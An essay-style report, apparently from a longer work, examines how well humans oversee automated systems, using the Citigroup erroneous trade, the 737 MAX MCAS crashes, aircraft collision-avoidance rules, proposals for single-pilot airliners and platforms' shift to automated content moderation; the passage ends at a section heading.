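According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. At 8:54 on a bank holiday morning, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

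The trader did check the total, but the field was showing a wrong value because a data feed was down. The software had replaced the missing price with minus one, multiplied it by the quantity and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the figure the trader expected.

A pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. The warning about the basket's total value would have been the most useful, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. A last window did show a total, by then about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

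| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Blocked by limits that the trader could not override | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the trading system, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Automatic controls blocked, rejected or suspended about 94 per cent of the basket by value. The remainder could still have done severe damage, but the algorithm was spreading its sales over the whole day. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 9:10, when the trader cancelled the rest. Meanwhile, an index of European shares had fallen about 4 per cent, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

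The people supervising the algorithm did not catch the mistake. The team that normally watched such trades was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. That desk was busy calling colleagues and reading the newswires to find out why the market had fallen. Another monitoring team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the mistake alone, after noticing on a risk screen that the position was large, negative and growing.

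A human was in the loop in the strictest sense and approved the order three times. The regulators put more weight on the design than on carelessness. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) says the warnings could easily be "clicked through" and that the regulator had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls in the preceding years.

Both regulators thought the most important missing control was an absolute limit on the value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA found that the same limit in London would have stopped the entire order. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

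The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had made four changes to its automatic controls. It gave London a $4 billion limit on baskets, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, added a limit based on how much of a share normally trades in a day, and put the price threshold back to 5 per cent.

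## Pilots and final authority over aircraft

Airlines have automated most of the flying but still keep two pilots at the controls. Pilots of modern airliners work through the autopilot and flight management computer for about 99 per cent of a trip, according to FlightGlobal. The public has heard assurances that pilots will stay aboard and that they will have final authority over the aircraft. Either assurance can fail without the other, because software can overrule a pilot who is in the cockpit, and a person on the ground could have final authority over an aircraft with nobody in it.

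### Boeing's soft limits and Airbus's hard ones

Most airliners designed since the late 1980s are "fly-by-wire", meaning a computer sits between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. The computer can therefore block a pilot's command, and Boeing and Airbus disagree about when it should.

Boeing's stated philosophy is that "the pilot is the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane", according to a textbook quoted in Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy*. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls resist and alarms sound as the aircraft nears its safe limits, but Airways explains that a pilot can push past these "soft stops" in an emergency. Airbus programs hard limits instead. If a pilot tries to roll an Airbus A320 to 80 degrees, the computer normally stops the roll at 67. The limits disappear after certain failures,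 but the crew has no switch to turn them off.

Airbus argues that hard limits let pilots get the most out of the aircraft with less risk of over-controlling it, according to *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999). A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computer will climb as steeply as it can without stalling. In a Boeing, the pilot has to find that limit by feel. Airbus's philosophy also gives the pilot "final authority", according to *Main differences between Airbus and Boeing*, an anonymous summary by alf5071h on a pilots' forum.

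The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. Its crew pulled out with a force of around 5 g, roughly twice what the aircraft was designed to withstand, and landed with parts of the tail missing. Everybody survived. If a computer had held the aircraft to its limit, the crew would have needed more height to recover. But the crew had let the aircraft roll into the dive while dealing with a failed engine, and hard limits might have prevented that.

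Hard limits depend on the computer having accurate data about what the aircraft is doing. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia twice pitched its nose down because a faulty unit had sent false data about the angle of the wings to the air. The captain pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. More than 100 people were injured. FlightGlobal calls the Airbus and Boeing systems "equally valid", and no accident statistics clearly favour either. But Airbus had told its customers that the computer would set limits, while Boeing had said that the pilot came first, and the 737 MAX tested Boeing's assurance.

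### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At steep nose-up angles, the engines made the nose rise more easily, so the control column felt lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to correct this.

1. A small vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
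2. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and the sensor gave a high reading, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds.
3. The pilots could interrupt it with thumb switches on the control column. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS began another push.
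4. Pulling back on the column, which stops automatic stabiliser movements of this kind on older 737s, did not stop MCAS.
5. To stop it for good, the pilots had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, then adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing did not tell pilots about any of this. With the agreement of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it left MCAS out of the flight manual. Boeing expected the software to act very rarely, and thought pilots would treat a malfunction like any other runaway stabiliser, which they already had a procedure for. Pilots who had flown the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training.

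Boeing's safety analysis followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a problem within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing also did not test in a simulator what would happen if a false reading repeatedly triggered MCAS.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit, and the crew eventually used the cutout switches and flew on. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found that nobody repaired the fault because the crew had not fully recorded the problem.

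The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. The bad sensor also set off a stall warning and false speed and altitude alerts, so the pilots were trying to work out several problems at once. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the thumb switches. He then handed control to the first officer, who used the switches more briefly, and the nose dropped further each time MCAS pushed it down. The aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The flight lasted less than 12 minutes, based on the times in AirInsight (2019).

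AirlineRatings quotes the investigators as saying that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve" what the aircraft was doing, and that the assumptions about pilots' responses had "turned out to be incorrect". They also faulted the sensor's repair, the airline's record-keeping and the crew's teamwork. Nobody had told the pilots that the software existed, and it left them the hardest part of the job, as one well-known theory of automation would predict.

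In November 2018 Boeing and the FAA reminded crews about the cutout switches, and Boeing described MCAS to airlines. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, and MCAS pushed the nose down. This crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim motor. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), and all 157 people aboard died.

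Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS and the faulty data it received. Their American and French counterparts agreed that MCAS had pushed the aircraft down but objected that the final report included too little about how the crew had managed speed and thrust. They also thought a bird had probably broken the sensor, whereas the Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault. In both accounts, a single failed part had again caused MCAS to counteract the crew.

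Ethiopia grounded the MAX that day, China a day later, and the FAA on 13 March (Fehrm, 2020, *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*). The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

On the original MAX, Boeing's assurance about the pilot's authority was "kept in wording only". Boeing could say that its principle had survived, because the crews always had switches that would disconnect the stabiliser motor. But final authority is of little use to a pilot who doesn't know what is moving the stabiliser or lacks the strength to move it back.

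### What the redesign changed

Three of the six design problems the FAA identified with the MAX concerned MCAS alone, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*. The new software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It pushes the nose down only once for each genuine high reading, not repeatedly. It also cannot move the stabiliser too far for a pilot to hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

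Boeing added a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors, rewrote the emergency procedures, and rerouted wiring that could have caused the stabiliser to run away by itself. Airlines had to test each aircraft's sensors and fly it once before carrying passengers again, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. Pilots now had to train for MCAS failures in a simulator (Congressional Research Service, *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*, 2020).

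After the redesign, MCAS still acts without the crew's approval, so there is no human in the loop. But a human on the loop is now realistic, because the crew knows about the software and can physically overpower it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carried out its own design review rather than rely on the FAA's word, and described it in the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

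### When the machine outranks the controller

After a collision over southern Germany, airlines learned that pilots should almost always follow the computer's instructions for avoiding another aircraft, so the MAX crashes don't show that pilots should always overrule the computer.

Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two airliners are about to collide, the system instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same height near the town of Überlingen. The only controller at work, in Zurich, was covering two workstations. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb.

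The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, while the Boeing's crew obeyed their own system, which had told them to descend. The controller did not know what either system had advised, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the systems gave their instructions. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, 52 of them children.

German investigators found that the international rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in the same way 17 months before the accident, when one crew followed a controller and the other followed the collision-avoidance system. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow the system's instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

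The rule gives the collision-avoidance system priority over the controller because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate instantly, whereas a controller sees a radar picture that is several seconds old and has to speak to one crew at a time. A pilot still flies the manoeuvre and may refuse it for safety, though Airbus has since begun offering an autopilot that can fly it while the crew watches.

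Nobody has a reliable count of the lives this rule has saved, because it is usually impossible to know whether two aircraft that passed safely would otherwise have collided. Engineers revised the software after Überlingen to make it better at reversing its advice when one crew does not comply, and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) covers a rule change that lets aircraft in Europe carry either that version or a newer system.

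### The fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force does have a count for another machine that takes over from people, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the force of a turn. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up.

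The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In one case, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, an allied pilot passed out during a training flight, leaving no one able to fly the F-16, and the aircraft recovered by itself.

The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, and that such crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 deaths. The 98 per cent figure is an estimate, but the 12 pilots did survive. Some of them might have recovered without the system, though an unconscious pilot in a dive had little chance of doing so.

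This software and MCAS both move the controls without the pilot's permission, but differences in how they were designed and introduced may explain why this software saved pilots while MCAS killed them. The Air Force told its pilots what the system did and gave them an override, according to Defence Blog. The designers' first rule was that it must do no harm, and their second was that it must not get in the pilot's way. It therefore waits until the last moment, when a competent pilot would already have pulled up, whereas MCAS could act on one bad reading while the pilots were flying well. Before the Air Force adopted the software, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command.

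### From five in the cockpit to two

The assurance that pilots will stay aboard has a longer history, and crews shrank for much of that time. A long-distance airliner of the 1940s might have had two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Better radios and navigation equipment made the radio operator and navigator unnecessary. By the 1970s, computers could monitor the aircraft's systems, and manufacturers wanted to do without the flight engineer.

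The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, argued that new jets needed a third crew member and threatened a national stoppage in early 1981. President Reagan appointed a task force, which concluded that July that two pilots could fly the new jets safely. ALPA accepted the result. Boeing had already built some 767s with a flight engineer's station and converted them for a two-pilot crew. By 1989, even its new 747 needed only two pilots.

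The disaster the union warned of did not happen. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the following decades, though much of that improvement came from better engines, training and warning systems. The old requirement for a flight engineer on large jets is labelled "abandoned".

Supporters of smaller crews can fairly cite this precedent, but the task force had a kind of evidence that does not yet exist for one-pilot airliners. Smaller jets such as the DC-9 had been flying passengers with two pilots since the 1960s, so regulators could examine years of ordinary service before deciding.

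### One pilot at the controls

EU rules require two pilots on every commercial jet flight, and on other commercial flights in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault, a French maker of business jets, applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. The industry calls this extended minimum crew operations. A later stage might leave one pilot aboard for the whole flight, with help from the ground.

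Airlines had reason to be interested because this plan could let some long flights leave with two pilots instead of the three or four they now carry so that pilots can take turns resting, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. Airbus worked with Cathay Pacific on the idea for the A350, Claims Journal (2023) reported, citing Reuters. Airbus argued that pilots would also be better rested.

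EASA commissioned a study led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They considered rest periods of up to 150 minutes and found several unsolved problems.

- **Collapse.** A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are slower or less accurate, especially if the pilot is confused but still awake.
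- **Waking up.** A pilot's thinking can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep. The trial procedure barred the woken pilot from helping for 15 minutes, but most crews found it hard to obey. In an emergency they probably wouldn't.
- **Mistakes.** A lone pilot has nobody to check a decision. In one simulated emergency the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error came to light only when the colleague returned and they went through the options together.
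- **The toilet.** Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is less than 150 minutes. A pilot who cannot wait leaves the aircraft to somebody who has just woken up.

The study concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" could not currently be demonstrated, which is a weaker claim than that such flights would be dangerous. Some results were encouraging. Crews whose rest had just been interrupted handled an engine fire as well as other crews did, though few pilots took part, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Pilots are already allowed to nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the equipment they planned to install, so the study could not test it.

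Rutten and colleagues also expected no economic benefit, because they assumed that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. They could not say whether pilots would be less tired.

EASA accepted the conclusion and said it would concentrate on "smart cockpit" technology, such as alertness monitoring, in aircraft that still have two pilots. Any later reduction in crew would depend on data from those flights.

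### A rule that went back to two

On 29 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended an exemption that had let owners fly several Cessna Citation business jets alone if they met certain conditions. The jets were certified for two pilots and now need a second pilot again (Htin 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The exemption had lasted 40 years and covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

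The FAA rejected the special rule for Citation jets because of widespread breaches of its conditions and fatal accidents, according to the German news article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026). The two-pilot requirement for these jets is labelled "reversed". The jets are old and flown by private owners rather than airline captains, so the accidents are weak evidence about an A350 in cruise. The breaches are more relevant, because a regulator that allows one pilot on conditions has to be able to tell whether people are meeting them.

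### Landing with nobody flying

The strongest argument for automation in small aircraft is that many have only one pilot. In 2020 the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland, first on a single-engine Piper. A passenger can turn it on with a button if the pilot collapses, or it can turn itself on if it detects that the pilot has stopped responding. It picks an airport by weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can take back control with one switch.

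Garmin's Autoland system made its first complete landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure on its way to the Denver area. The system turned on automatically. The two pilots were wearing oxygen masks and could have taken back control, but according to the operator, they were conscious and chose to let the system finish the landing.

Autoland takes over from the pilot only to land an aircraft that would otherwise probably crash, so it can be worth having even if it lands less reliably than a healthy pilot. An airliner that never carried a pilot would have to perform better than two healthy pilots on every flight.

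### Forecasts that came too early

People who expected pilots to disappear have often been wrong as well. In 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic without anybody touching the controls from take-off to landing. A crew was aboard to watch, and airlines still carry pilots nearly 80 years later. More recent predictions that pilots would disappear gave specific dates.

| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
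|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer: airliners for a single pilot between 2020 and 2025 | None has entered service |
| February 2017 | Dubai's transport authority: pilotless air taxis from that July | The service did not start |
| August 2017 | The bank UBS: remotely controlled passenger aircraft technically possible by 2025 | No airline flies one |
| About 2023 | Talk in the industry of an A350 with a reduced crew by 2026 | Stalled |
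| 2023 | EASA: limited one-pilot cruising perhaps from 2027 | EASA's 2025 findings put it off indefinitely |

UBS's forecast is partly defensible because it was about what would be technically possible. FLYER describes an Airbus A350 that has already taxied, taken off and landed by itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls. The forecasters were mostly right that computers would be able to fly the aircraft on routine flights, but they underestimated how long it would take to prove that computers could cope when something goes wrong.

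In 2023 China certified the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft that carries passengers with no pilot, and in 2025 it licensed operators to sell short flights. The prediction that no paying passenger would ever fly without a pilot has therefore failed. The assurance that airliners will have two pilots at the controls is labelled "kept" as of December 2026.

### Unions, passengers and the burden of proof

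Pilots' unions claim much of the credit for this. In 2023 they launched a worldwide campaign, Safety Starts with 2. Two years later, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, said that "after sustained advocacy, that push has stalled" (Francis 2025, *RCO Update*). The union had collected letters of support from 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators, and secured budget language against spending federal money on smaller airline crews. In December 2026, flight attendants, ground staff and air traffic controllers joined the campaign through the International Transport Workers' Federation, according to the federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

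The unions have jobs to protect, and ALPA's mistake about flight engineers is a reason not to take their word on safety. But EASA's objections were about sleep, illness and error, and would apply even if no union existed. Nobody formally proposed one-pilot cruising at ICAO's 2025 assembly. Ambrosi credits the unions' preparation, but a simpler explanation is that EASA had published its study a few months earlier, leaving supporters with little evidence to present. The unions probably have more influence in Congress, where they could make the two-pilot rule politically difficult to change even after better evidence arrives.

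Passengers seem to agree with the pilots. In a poll commissioned by ALPA, 73 per cent said they would never feel comfortable flying without two pilots in the cockpit. ALPA is a pilots' union and has an interest in that result, but UBS, which was promoting the savings from pilotless aircraft, also found in 2017 that 54 per cent of people would be unlikely to board one. Neither survey shows what passengers would do if a flight with one pilot were much cheaper, or if the airline never told them about the change, just as few passengers on the 737 MAX knew what MCAS was.

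Certification has probably mattered most, and its record is mixed. The FAA approved the original 737 MAX on an assumption about pilots that two crashes disproved. It also let Boeing leave the flight-control software out of the manual, so pilots, who were best placed to object, did not know about it. For one-pilot cruising, manufacturers had to ask openly for a rule change and show that the new arrangement was as safe as the old one. The rule stayed in place because they could not show this.

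The question is still open. ICAO was discussing smaller crews in the spring of 2026, according to ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026). That September, developers demonstrated AI cockpit systems in Cologne while EASA worked on specific requirements for them (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). EASA wants such equipment proven on flights with two pilots aboard. If it is, those flights will supply the years of service data that regulators had in 1981 and Airbus lacked in 2025.

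## Human reviewers on social media platforms

Social media companies make far more decisions than airlines or armies do. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers eight platforms. In the second half of 2025, these platforms filed 630 million notices with the European Union, about 3.4 million a day, explaining why they had removed or restricted something.

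Companies call this work content moderation. A human is in the loop if a post stays up until a reviewer decides to remove it. If software removes the post by itself, no human is in the loop at that moment, though a reviewer may restore it after the user appeals. The companies' best-known assurances were about how many people they would employ, so they did not distinguish between these arrangements.

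### Ten thousand at Google, twenty thousand at Facebook

In December 2017 YouTube was facing criticism for hosting extremist and disturbing videos. Its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, responded with a post, *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*. She wrote that YouTube's owner, Google, would bring the number of people dealing with content that might break its rules "to over 10,000 in 2018". Human reviewers "remain essential", she wrote, because judging a video in context takes human judgment. In May 2018 she repeated the number, to be reached by the end of that year, in the Los Angeles Times' *YouTube says it’s working to be a safer place for advertisers*.

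Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a similar promise to US senators on 10 April 2018, saying that Facebook would have "more than 20,000 people working on security and content review" by the end of that year (*Zuckerberg admits he’s nowhere near defining hate speech*). Facebook had about 15,000 such workers at the time, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook’s Problems?* (2018).

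Both promises are labelled "kept". The Financial Times was still describing a team of 10,000 at YouTube in 2020, and Facebook said it had about 30,000 people working on safety and security by the end of 2018, roughly half of them reviewers. But neither executive had promised that a person would look at a post before the company removed it, or that the workforce would stay that large.

Zuckerberg did not present human review as a lasting safeguard. According to Inverse, he told senators in 2018 that Facebook would make more errors than he liked until it automated more of the work. He said hate speech was one of the hardest problems because it depends on nuances of language, but he was optimistic that AI tools could flag it more accurately in five to ten years, between 2023 and 2028.

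Wojcicki's post also contained a strong argument for automation. In about six months, YouTube's software had assessed as much material for violent extremism as 180,000 people could have done working full time, 18 times the workforce she was promising. Judging what the software found was a much smaller job. YouTube removed 8.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2017, or about 13 per working day for each of 10,000 people. Reviewers also had to watch flagged videos that turned out to be harmless, and not all of the 10,000 were reviewers, but it was workable to have software search for videos and people judge them.

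### March 2020

The pandemic was an unplanned test of what human reviewers contributed. On 16 March 2020 YouTube announced that it would have fewer staff in its offices and that "automated systems will start removing some content without human review". It called the change temporary and warned that the software would remove some videos that hadn't broken its rules. YouTube would mostly not issue strikes, which can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. People would still decide appeals, though more slowly.

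Other companies gave similar warnings. Zuckerberg said Facebook might be "a little less effective in the near term", according to Michigan Public (2020), and Twitter cautioned that its systems could miss context.

The table combines YouTube's published figures for the end of 2019, reported by the online-video news site Tubefilter (2020), with later figures reported by Tubefilter, MyJoyOnline and The Verge Today.

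| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 109,000 | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 22% | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The last quarter of 2019 is the best baseline, because the first quarter of 2020 includes two weeks of the new arrangement. The rates are approximate because YouTube reinstated some videos in a later quarter than it removed them. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* also records that the company later revised some appeal figures for 2019.

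YouTube reinstated 160,000 videos in the spring, but would have reinstated only about 77,000 if it had put back the same share of removals as in the previous quarter. The number of mistaken removals was probably higher than 160,000, since creators appealed fewer than 3 per cent of removals.

YouTube had changed its standards at the same time, so this was not a clean comparison of software with people. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube explained that it could have removed only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos up. It chose instead to "cast a wider net" and accept more mistakes, especially over child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled. Some of the extra errors therefore came from deliberate policy rather than from any weakness of the software.

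But YouTube faced that choice only because it was short of reviewers. It said that every quarter, reviewers normally cleared millions of videos that its software had flagged. Those videos don't appear in the appeal figures because they were never removed. They are probably the best evidence of how much human reviewers helped YouTube's users.

By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people, whose decisions "tend to be more nuanced in areas like hate speech, medical misinformation or harassment" (reposted in Low, 2020). YouTube also needed people's decisions to train the software. The March 2020 change is labelled "reversed", although YouTube brought back only "more" reviewers and did not say that a reviewer would again see every video before removal.

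The appeal figures have since improved. For a later quarter, Google's *Transparency Report* gives 9.5 million removals and 482,453 appeals, of which 15 per cent succeeded. Better software could explain the improvement, but so could more weak appeals, since creators were now contesting 5 per cent of removals.

### Why companies want fewer reviewers

The volume of posts is one reason to automate, and speed is another. A video can gather viewers while it waits for a reviewer. In 2017 Wojcicki said software let YouTube take down nearly half of violent extremist content within two hours of upload.

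The work can also harm the people who do it. Reviewers spend their shifts looking at killings, abuse and cruelty, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. When software recognises another copy of a video that someone has already judged, nobody else has to watch it. This is a good argument for automating repetitive cases, but a weaker one for automating new or ambiguous cases, which somebody still has to see.

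Meta, Facebook's parent company, has changed how it moderates content several times since these arguments became common. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme with outside organisations in the United States and let users add context through Community Notes. It also stopped using software to look for less serious violations, relying on user reports instead. Meta said its systems had been making too many mistakes and removing too much harmless speech. It cut back both outside fact-checkers and automatic enforcement, which doesn't fit a simple story of machines replacing people.

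A few months later NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported on internal documents describing Meta's plan to automate up to 90 per cent of the reviews that check, before a new feature launches, whether it could endanger users' privacy or safety. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. That could be a sensible division, but a person or a program first has to decide which features are low-risk, and a dangerous feature misclassified at that stage might never reach a human reviewer.

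In March 2026 Meta said that over "the next few years" it would deploy more advanced AI and reduce its "reliance on third-party vendors", as quoted by Social Media Today. Many of its reviewers work for contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said the new systems must first "consistently perform better than our current methods", which it will judge for itself. In Meta's early tests, the AI detected twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams did, according to TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*.

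Meta also promised to keep people for some decisions. eMarketer's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* lists appeals over accounts and reports to the police. This promise is much narrower than the practice Zuckerberg described to the Senate in 2018, when he said of flagged content that "we have those people look at it". That practice has since narrowed. According to Social Media Today, the number of moderators Meta reports for the EU fell 23 per cent, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report.

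TikTok has gone further. In October 2024 it cut hundreds of jobs, many of them in Malaysia, as it moved more moderation to AI. In 2025 it planned to close a moderation department of about 150 people in Berlin and put hundreds of jobs at risk in London. TikTok said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using better technology. The Berlin staff went on strike, complaining that they had trained the software meant to replace them. In Britain the Communication Workers Union called the AI immature and warned that the cuts would put users at risk. The unions were defending their members' jobs, as the pilots' unions were, but moderators also see the software's mistakes first-hand.

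TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 41 per cent, according to Social Media Today (2026). However, the number rose by 64 between the last two reports. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1 per cent of them without human review.

To check every removal, each TikTok moderator would have had to handle about 28,000 in six months, or roughly 220 every working day. That leaves about two minutes for each, with no time for appeals, users' reports or the harmless videos that software flags by mistake. TikTok could not put a human in the loop for every removal with its present staff, and would probably struggle even with the staff it had in 2024.

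### A right to a person on appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, lets software make the first decision to remove a post, as long as the platform tells the user about it. The act requires human involvement if the user appeals.

Article 20 gives users a free way to complain to the platform about a decision. Its sixth paragraph, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide these complaints under the "supervision" of suitably qualified people and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

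The natural reading of the sentence is that a person must contribute to each decision. A platform might argue that "supervision" requires only a human on the loop, such as a manager who watches software settle complaints in bulk. That is hard to square with the second half of the sentence, because a decision that software reached alone was solely automated even if a manager was watching. But the paragraph doesn't specify how much a person must contribute, so a reviewer who agrees with the software out of habit may still satisfy it.

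According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions breaks the Digital Services Act, partly because Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their side or supply evidence. A human reviewer who sees only the post and the software's decision has little reason to disagree with that decision. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that auditors' negative opinions were concentrated on content moderation, particularly Article 20, which covers complaint handling. That article has requirements besides human review, so a negative opinion does not necessarily mean that software was deciding complaints alone.

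### What platforms count as automated

The act also requires platforms to send the Commission a notice about each decision for a public database, and requires the largest platforms to publish reports with totals twice a year. Since early 2026 those reports have followed a common format, which the Commission said would make it easy to compare platforms and to check the reports against the database (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026).

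Anyone comparing them has to watch the word "automated", which has at least three meanings.

| Where the figure appears | What "automated" means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's announcement of 2017 | Software flagged the video; a person may have decided | 98% of videos removed for violent extremism |
| EU database | Separate answers on whether software found the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated | 91% of TikTok's notices were fully automated in late 2025 |
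| Platforms' EU reports | Software acted without human review | 94.1% of TikTok's removals in early 2026 |

The first meaning allows for a human in the loop for every removal, and the third rules it out. "Partly automated" could mean that a reviewer made the decision with some help or that software did nearly everything.

Trujillo and colleagues compared the two EU sources for the second half of 2025 and found that they often conflict. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. When the researchers counted Facebook's partly automated decisions as fully automated, the two sources roughly agreed. Facebook may therefore be marking decisions as "partly automated" in the database that it counts as automated in its reports.

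X told the database that people had made nearly all of its moderation decisions without any automation, usually on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. X's separate report was among the best of the eight, so they suspect that different teams prepare the report and the database entries.

### First decisions and appeals

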